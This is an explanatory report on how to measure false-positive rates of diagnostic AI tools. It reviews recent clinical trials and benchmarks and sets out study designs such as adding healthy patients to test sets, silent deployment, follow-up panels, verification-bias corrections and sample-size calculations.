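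In two other 2026 reports, AI tools seemed to help with diagnosis but did not improve the final result. The first is the ALLIANCE trial, a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, according to RheumNow. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed complex rheumatology cases using either Prof. Valmed or conventional search tools.

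| | With Prof. Valmed | With conventional tools |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before using the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Accuracy after using the tool | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The software saved nearly two minutes per case but did not improve accuracy. Working alone, it was also right in 33.3% of cases, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*, so physicians using the software did no better than the software by itself. The trial used written scenarios with published diagnoses, so it resembles the hard-case benchmarks more than a clinic, and its main results do not measure false alarms in healthy people.

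*Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the second, a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. It covers ten studies of AI tools in routine outpatient care, from 2011 to 2025. Unlike a chatbot, many of these tools look for a single condition. One that reads electrocardiograms raised the odds of a new diagnosis of a weakly pumping heart by 32%. Another, which searches health records for signs of dementia, did not improve detection. Neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit. In one, on muscle and joint problems, patients functioned better with usual care.

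The evidence for earlier detection is therefore more mixed than the summary's opening claim that algorithms spot conditions faster suggests. Even for the successful heart tool, the rise in new diagnoses reflects only the correct alerts. To judge the burden of false alarms, a clinic would also need to know how many people had a heart scan because of the tool and turned out to be well.

### How clinicians hide a system's errors

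A clinician who dismisses a false alarm protects the patient but also keeps the error out of a trial's results. In a hypothetical example, two systems each check 950 patients who have no serious disease.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 190 | 38 |
| False alarms that clinicians act on | 38 | 38 |
| System's false-positive rate | 20% | 4% |
| Patients referred unnecessarily | 4% | 4% |

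A trial that counts referrals would show no difference between the two systems, even though System A raises five times as many false alarms, because the clinicians dismiss 152 of them. That result would be accurate for these clinicians using these systems. But if a company offered System A directly to the public, no clinician would be there to dismiss those alarms.

Clinicians filter out only some of an AI's harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a *Nature Health* audit of an earlier version of AI Consult, physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits. Of these recommendations, 67 ended up in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they were not accepting everything. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly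 better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Clinicians who ignore much of the advice may therefore let fewer errors reach patients, but may also lose good suggestions at nearly the same rate.

The amount of advice clinicians ignore also changes with circumstances. In the 2025 Penda study, red alerts initially remained unresolved in 35–40% of visits in both the AI group and the comparison group. After Penda began coaching its staff, the share in the AI group fell to 20%. In contrast, doctors' use of SHAKED, a decision support system built from several language models, declined in an emergency department that tested it. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks, and that each extra hour on shift cut the odds of a doctor opening the software by 28%. Reviewers rated 99 of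 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, and researchers recorded no adverse events among the 1,138 patients. That absence of adverse events may be partly due to disuse, since the software couldn't mislead doctors who didn't open it.

A second gap is that clinics rarely investigate patients without alerts any further. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her notice a heart problem in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and would also have found out if the infant's heart had been normal. But infants aren't sent to a specialist when the tool raises no alert or the officer dismisses an alert.

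This gap, a form of verification bias, matters more when the target condition is common. Suppose a system flags 200 of 1,000 patients and follow-up shows that 120 of the alarms were false. If the disease is rare and nearly all of the other 800 patients are free of it, the false-positive rate is about 120 in 920, or 13%. If the target is common, such as any condition that needs treatment, 400 of the 800 might have it, and the rate would be 120 in 520, or 23%. If staff dismissed many of the 200 alarms without checking them, the number of false alarms would also be unknown.

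A trial's choice of outcome can also hide false alarms. In the Nairobi trial, a child who had an unneeded blood test, received a normal result and recovered would count as a success. That is a sensible way to judge a health service, and the finding of no detectable harm is reassuring. But results on this outcome would barely change even if the tool raised many harmless false alarms.

### The planned test in a Boston emergency department

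Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients next. Researchers will work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to test how well it triages people in emergency waiting rooms, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), an Express Tribune article that carries a Reuters report. The announcement gives no start date, number of patients or main outcome.

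A trial in a waiting room would include the kinds of patients missing from the conference cases, including many whom staff will examine and send home. The task would also change from naming a disease to judging urgency, so the relevant false positive would be over-triage, which means rating a patient's condition as more urgent than it is.

The result will depend heavily on what the researchers compare MAI-DxO with. If they use the nurse's decision as the correct answer, they will build in the kind of over-triage that the Kaiser Permanente audit found. If nurses see the system's advice before they decide, they will filter out its mistakes. A low rate of over-triage would not show how often MAI-DxO names a disease in someone who has none, unless the researchers also record its suspected diagnoses and follow the patients who go home.

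## How to measure false positives among everyday patients

Researchers can already measure how often a diagnostic AI reports disease in healthy people. They could first test it on a set of cases that includes healthy people, then run it on real patients while hiding its answers from clinicians, and finally compare care with and without it in a randomised trial. The first two steps cost little and can expose a poor system before it affects anyone's care. Researchers would need to decide beforehand which kind of false positive to count.

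### Adding healthy people to a test set

An interactive benchmark like SDBench could include patients with colds, strained muscles or nothing wrong. It would also need patients whose symptoms resemble those of a serious disease they don't have. Without them, the other cases might be so easy that the benchmark would miss a problem with false positives.

Yu and colleagues searched hospital records for look-alikes. For each disease, they trained a simple program to pick out the measurements that best separated patients with the disease from patients without it. They then calculated how similar pairs of patients were on those measurements. They counted a patient without the disease as a look-alike of a patient with it if the two were more similar than three quarters of the pairs in which both patients had the disease. Researchers could apply this method to people whom an emergency department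 sent home.

The agent must also be able to answer "no disease found". Of existing benchmarks, EDBench-CP, from *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to allowing this. It contains 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain from MIMIC-IV. Because the researchers chose visits by complaint, the causes range from heart attacks to muscle pain and acid reflux. The most common final diagnosis is "chest pain", at 7.4%, so a model can be right without naming a disease.

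However, the hospital had admitted all of these patients, and the benchmark's main safety measure covers missed disease, not false alarms. In a test subset of 400 visits, 139 patients had a time-critical condition, such as a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung. The ten models missed between 24% and 45% of these cases. The researchers could measure false alarms without new patients by counting how often each model named one of the same conditions in the other 261. There is some reason to expect false alarms, because when models failed even with the full record, one of the leading errors was diagnosing more disease than the patient had.

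A benchmark for everyday care also needs to let models do more than test and diagnose. In 211 of 4,000 runs of EDBench-CP, models requested something the software did not offer, most often a way of managing the patient, such as waiting for a repeat measurement or calling a consultant. An everyday-care benchmark could let a model ask a patient with a headache to come back in four weeks, then tell the model whether the headache had gone.

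Other test sets have some of the right features. Hua and colleagues prepared 1,059 messages for CARE-Bench, and self-care or monitoring is the correct advice for 187 of them, but the set tests urgency, not diagnosis. A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, describes nine current benchmarks of clinical AI and mentions neither healthy patients nor false-positive rates for any of them. The closest is NOHARM, which separates the harm of doing too much from the harm of leaving something out. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 real cases, and some models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of the cases. But primary care doctors had already taken these cases to a specialist, so they are harder than average.

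### Simulated tests that can be wrong

Healthy patients in a benchmark are realistic only if their tests sometimes come back abnormal. Current benchmarks rarely allow this when the original record lacks a result. *AgentClinic* (2024) lets its simulator answer "Normal Readings" to any request for a missing result, and SDBench's Gatekeeper invents a plausible one. EDBench-CP replies that no result is available. This avoids inventing anything but, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, also reveals which tests the hospital staff did not order. Several models responded by ordering the same missing test repeatedly until they reached the 20-step limit.

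Simulated test results tend to follow the textbook too closely. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) compared simulated laboratory results with the real ones. Some real patients had a normal result on a test that is usually abnormal in their disease. One simulator changed 61% of these results to abnormal when it had the patient's history and diagnosis, and 39% when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. In a healthy person, the same tendency would probably turn a stray abnormal result into a normal one and so remove the false alarm. The simulators tested were open models that the researchers could run themselves, and SDBench's simulator may do better.

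Hiding the diagnosis from the simulator would not solve this. Zhu and colleagues found that giving simulators the diagnosis made their results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. The type of simulator mattered far more. By one measure, prompted general models preserved only 16–32% of the diagnostic information in real laboratory results, while DiagGym, a model trained on hospital records, preserved 72%.

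Benchmark designers could therefore base invented results on real data. For a yes-or-no test, the software could draw the result at random using the test's known error rate. For a blood panel, it could copy all the values from a real person of similar age and sex who turned out to be well. Copying the whole panel keeps related values, such as haemoglobin and red cell count, consistent. Since chance would affect each run, the designers should run every case several times and average across the runs.

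### Descriptions written before the answer

The description of the patient can also reveal too much. Zhu and colleagues gave four models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked the models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

| What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style of a benchmark, written from later records | 39.7% |
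| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diseases did not shrink these gaps. Some of the extra details could have come from what patients told the emergency doctor on arrival, which the hospital's data do not record. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

For healthy patients, hindsight could make a system look more specific than it is. A doctor who describes a patient's chest pain after a normal scan has little reason to dwell on details that seemed worrying at the time. The safest remedy is to test the system only on what staff recorded before they knew the diagnosis. Where that is impossible, researchers can report the system's score on early notes alongside its main score.

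Healthy people also describe themselves in different ways. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote cases to sound more emotional or hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. In cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions, the physicians' average accuracy changed by less than one point, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. A test set should therefore contain calm and worried versions of the same harmless complaint.

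### Enrolling patients by complaint

Even a good test set can only suggest what will happen in a clinic. To measure the actual false positive rate, researchers need a deployment-like population, a sample with the same mix of patients the system would be used on. The simplest way to get one is to enrol every patient who arrives with a given complaint between two dates, or on randomly chosen days that include nights and weekends. Researchers should never select patients by their final diagnosis.

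EDBench-CP shows other ways a benchmark can select patients. Wu and colleagues started with the 202,441 emergency stays that led to admission, out of about 425,000 in the hospital's emergency database. They removed patients without a discharge note and, later, 1,765 who had no electrocardiogram in the department. These rules make sense for a benchmark that needs complete records, but each depends on something staff did after assessing the patient.

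The recorded complaint can also be too narrow. In 1,887 of the 9,302 visits, chest pain was the main complaint in the discharge note, but the triage nurse had recorded something else, such as breathlessness or weakness. Researchers who enrol patients as they arrive can avoid this by asking everyone about all their symptoms.

For a public chatbot, the right population is the people who use it. The company could invite a random sample of users who describe a symptom and follow up those who agree. Worried people may be more willing to take part, so researchers should compare the first messages of those who accept and those who don't.

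Serious diseases are rare in such samples, so researchers may want to include extra cases to measure sensitivity. They must then weight each patient by their group's share of the real population divided by its share of the sample. In the EDBench-CP subset, for example, time-critical conditions make up 35% of cases, compared with only about 16% in the full set. Each patient with such a condition should count as 0.47 of a patient, and each of the others as 1.28.

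Weighting can change the results a great deal. If a model recognised 75% of the time-critical conditions and raised a false alarm in 10% of the other patients, its PPV would be 80% in the subset and 60% in the full set. If only 5% of all chest pain patients, including those sent home, had a time-critical condition, PPV would be 28%. The patients without disease also need weights if their mix in the study differs from the clinic's, for example if the study recruits as many people with panic attacks as with strained muscles but the clinic sees far more strains.

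### Deciding who was really well

Because no biopsy can prove that someone had only a cold, the best substitute is to follow every patient for a fixed period and then ask a panel of doctors to decide what each one had at the first visit. Research staff would phone the patients on set dates and search medical records for new diagnoses, hospital stays and deaths. Three doctors could then read each file independently and discuss any cases they disagreed on.

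The panel must not see the AI's answers, because a doctor who reads that a patient might have lupus may start to notice signs of it. But the panel should know how the patient fared later, since hindsight makes the reference standard trustworthy, even though it spoils a case description.

How long a study should follow patients depends on the disease. Two weeks, the period in the 2026 Nairobi trial, is probably enough to learn whether someone needed urgent care, but cancer may take a year or more to appear. If follow-up ends too soon, a correct suspicion of a slow-growing tumour will look like a false alarm, and if it goes on too long, diseases that began after the visit will look like misses. Researchers could limit both problems by reporting results at, for example, three and 12 months, and by having the panel judge whether the disease was probably already present at the visit.

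Many patients will be hard to reach, as most were in the 2025 Nairobi study. Researchers shouldn't assume these patients are well, but leaving them out could remove many of the healthy people the study needs. Searching clinic and hospital records can provide some of the missing information.

Errors by the panel matter more as the AI gets better. Suppose the panel judges 1,000 patients to be free of disease, but 20 have an undiagnosed disease. A system with a true false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 10 false alarms among the other 980. If it also recognised 16 of the 20 undiagnosed cases, the study would record 26 false positives and a rate of 2.6%. One doctor's opinion would be far too unreliable for this purpose. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, physicians agreed with the three-doctor majority on only 90.5% of simple yes-or-no questions.

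Some patients will still have unexplained symptoms when the study ends. Counting them all as healthy could penalise a system for alarms that later prove right, but excluding them would remove the borderline cases in which false alarms are most likely. Researchers can report the false-positive rate with and without these patients. Suppose that of 1,000 patients with no confirmed disease, 850 recover and 150 are still unwell without a diagnosis. If a system flagged 17 of the first group and 30 of the second, its false-positive rate would be 2.0% without the unexplained cases and 4.7% with them.

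### Checking people the AI did not flag

Checking only the patients the AI flagged is cheaper than fully investigating everyone, but it causes verification bias, which can make the results meaningless. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a system has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It would flag 800 people with the disease and 450 without it. The 8,750 people it did not flag would include 200 with the disease, and a study that checked only flagged patients would miss them.

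| Who receives the full check | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 95% |
| Only flagged patients | 100% | 0% |
| Flagged patients and a random tenth of the rest, without correction | 97.6% | 65.5% |
| The same patients, with correction | 80% | 95% |

When doctors check only flagged patients, the study contains no confirmed true negatives, so specificity appears to be zero. A random tenth of the unflagged patients would include about 20 with the disease and 855 without it. The correction is to count each of these people ten times, because each represents ten unflagged patients. This restores the 200 missed cases and 8,550 true negatives:

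specificity = 8,550 / (8,550 + 450) = 95%

A fairly small random sample is enough to estimate specificity well. The sensitivity estimate is less precise because it depends on only about 20 missed cases. By chance, the sample might instead contain 11 or 29 missed cases, which would put sensitivity at 88% or 73%.

The correction works only if the sample is random. If doctors chose the unflagged patients who looked sickest, multiplying by ten would greatly overestimate the number of missed cases. When a test is cheap, researchers can instead offer it to everyone with relevant symptoms, as the researchers in Kano did for malaria and anaemia.

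### How many patients a study needs

To estimate specificity with a margin of error *d*, researchers need roughly

*n* = 1.96² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / *d*²

patients without the disease. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval.

| Expected specificity | Margin of error | Disease-free patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | ±1 point | about 380 |
| 99% | ±0.5 points | about 1,520 |
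| 95% | ±1 point | about 1,820 |
| 95% | ±0.5 points | about 7,300 |

These numbers include only patients without the disease. If the target is cancer, nearly all GP patients are free of it, so the study would need to enrol only slightly more than 1,520 people. If the target is any disease at all, perhaps a quarter of patients are free of it, and the study would need about 6,100. If researchers could not reach one in five of those patients, they would have to enrol about 7,600.

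A small study can miss false positives that a larger one would find. A system that raises false alarms in 1% of healthy people has a 5% chance of raising none in a sample of 300. As a rule of thumb, zero errors among *n* people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. The held-out part of CARE-Bench has 49 messages for which self-care is the right advice. Even if a model never recommended too much care for any of them, its true rate of such errors could be about 6%.

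### Running the system silently

The next step is silent deployment: running the AI on live patients while hiding its output from them and from staff, much as in the comparison group of the 2025 Nairobi study. The AI receives the same hurried notes it would in real use and must answer before anyone knows the patient's outcome. Since doctors can't see the answer, it can't influence their diagnosis or lead to an unneeded scan.

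Researchers should save the model's whole reply, including suspected diseases, recommended tests and advice on urgency, so that they can apply several definitions of a false positive to the same patients. They should also save the date, the model version and the exact instructions given to the model, since the instructions can affect the false positive rate.

Hiding the AI's alerts from staff raises an ethical problem when it detects an emergency they seem to have missed. A doctor outside the study team could review the most urgent alerts within about an hour and contact the clinic if necessary. This would slightly change those patients' care, but they are few and the researchers can report them separately.

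A silent system also cannot order tests or talk to anyone. Researchers can learn that it would have ordered a scan, but not what it would have concluded from the result. To test a chatbot that takes patients' histories, researchers could have patients answer its questions before an appointment and withhold its conclusions. They would also have to keep the transcript from doctors, because the chatbot's questions might influence the doctors' own.

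### A trial that counts false alarms in both groups

Only a trial can show what false alarms do to patients. Researchers could randomly assign clinics or clinicians to work with or without the AI, and count the following in both groups:

- tests ordered, and how many were normal
- referrals, and how many ended without a diagnosis
- diagnoses that a doctor later withdrew
- serious diseases that staff found late or missed

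The comparison group is essential because doctors also raise false alarms without AI. If doctors withdrew 30 diagnoses per 1,000 patients in the AI group and 40 in the comparison group, the AI group would have fewer false alarms, even though 30 might seem high on its own. Missed disease belongs on the list because a clinic that tested nobody would order no unneeded tests but would miss disease that testing could have found.

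Counting withdrawn diagnoses misses errors that no one has questioned, so a clinic that never checks its diagnoses will appear to make no mistakes. The panel should therefore review a random sample of the diagnoses that still stand in each group.

Comparing two groups takes more patients than measuring one rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 1% to 2%, a trial needs about 2,300 disease-free patients in each group. If it assigns clinicians instead of patients, it needs more, because patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care. The number grows by a factor of

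1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* measures how alike those patients' results are, from 0 to 1. The 2026 Nairobi trial had about 94 patients per clinical officer. With a *ρ* of 0.01, the factor would be 1.93, and each group would need about 4,500 disease-free patients.

### What breast screening has already achieved

Studies of this size are possible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In one group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

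Radiologists in the AI group called back 1,110 of 53,043 women for more tests and found cancer in 338. The other 772, or 1.5%, were false positives. To learn whom the screening had missed, Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which appear between two rounds of screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women, or about 82, which gives

sensitivity = 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

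Without AI, sensitivity was 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups (confidence interval 98.4% to 98.6%). A news report by RACGP, the Australian college of GPs, gives false-positive rates of 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it. The AI group therefore had better detection with almost the same number of false alarms, and the trial was large enough to measure this precisely.

False positives are much easier to measure in breast screening, though. Radiologists look for one disease, and they either call a woman back or don't. Further imaging and a biopsy can usually settle whether she has cancer, and studies have plenty of disease-free participants because very few women who attend have it. A person who tells a chatbot about tiredness may receive a list of six diseases and some advice, and no single test can show whether all of it was wrong.

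MASAI also measured the decisions of radiologists who used software, not the software's own false alarms. In a study of a chatbot that people use without a doctor, no doctor would catch the false alarms, so the silent stage would matter more.

### What reporting standards and regulators ask for

Reporting standards already cover much of this design. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out what researchers should disclose about such studies. More than 240 people took part in the process behind it. Sounderajah and Liu also worked on SDBench. Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* are directly relevant to false positives.

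| Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | How they identified patients, for example by symptoms, and whether they took them consecutively, at random or for convenience |
| 17b | Whether the people who decided the true diagnosis could see the AI's results |
| 19 | How they handled unclear results |
| 22 | The intended number of patients and the reason for it |
| 26b | Which other diagnoses the patients without the target disease had |
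| 28 | Whether the target disease is as common in the data as in the population the system is for |

These items require disclosure but don't prescribe a study design. A team that tests only sick people can comply with item 28 by saying so, much as Nori and colleagues did in their limitations section.

DECIDE-AI is a 2022 guideline for the first small studies of AI in live care. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers who follow it describe the intended patients, report how often users disagreed with the system, and record any changes to the system during the study.

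In its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends studying people who represent those the test is for, and warns that accuracy estimates may otherwise be biased. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use test data that are sufficiently representative and statistically suitable for the people on whom the system will be used. Neither text sets a maximum false-positive rate. American and European device law both depend heavily on the purpose a company declares, so a general chatbot may escape these requirements if its maker says it is not for diagnosis, even if millions of people use it that way.

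### Cost, delay and models that change

A study that follows several thousand patients for a year is expensive, but researchers can keep the cost manageable by phoning everyone and fully investigating only flagged patients and a random sample of the rest. The 2026 Nairobi trial enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in about three months. Unneeded care is also expensive. In the American comparison of care plans, the AI plans cost $217 more per visit than the doctors' plans. Over 10,000 visits, following such plans would add about $2.2 million, enough to spend $285 on each patient in a study of 7,600.

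Delay is a more serious objection because a good system could help people in the meantime. But researchers can measure over-triage within weeks and unneeded referrals within a few months, and leave slow diseases such as cancer until later. MASAI reported false-positive rates from an interim analysis well before the count of interval cancers was finished. Clinics where a doctor reviews each suggestion could also start using a system before the public does, since the doctor can stop some false alarms.

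The hardest objection is that the model may be obsolete before the study ends. MASAI enrolled its first patients in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, and language models change far faster than that. But if researchers running a silent study keep the original notes and the panel's decisions, they can test each new model on the same patients in a few days, without waiting another year to learn who was well. They would have to keep the data private so that the answers didn't end up in a model's training text.

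This works less well for systems that ask questions. A new model may ask about something the original patients never mentioned, and the researchers would have to invent the answer or leave it blank, as benchmark designers do now. The mix of patients may also change over the years. Researchers should therefore also test each new version on a small group of new patients. Among 300 disease-free people, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms. If an update increased the rate to 5%, there would be about 15, enough to reveal the problem before a wider release.

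The FDA already has a procedure that could cover such updates. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. For a diagnostic AI, the plan could require the company to rerun the AI on the stored patient records and could set a limit on false positives in the new group.
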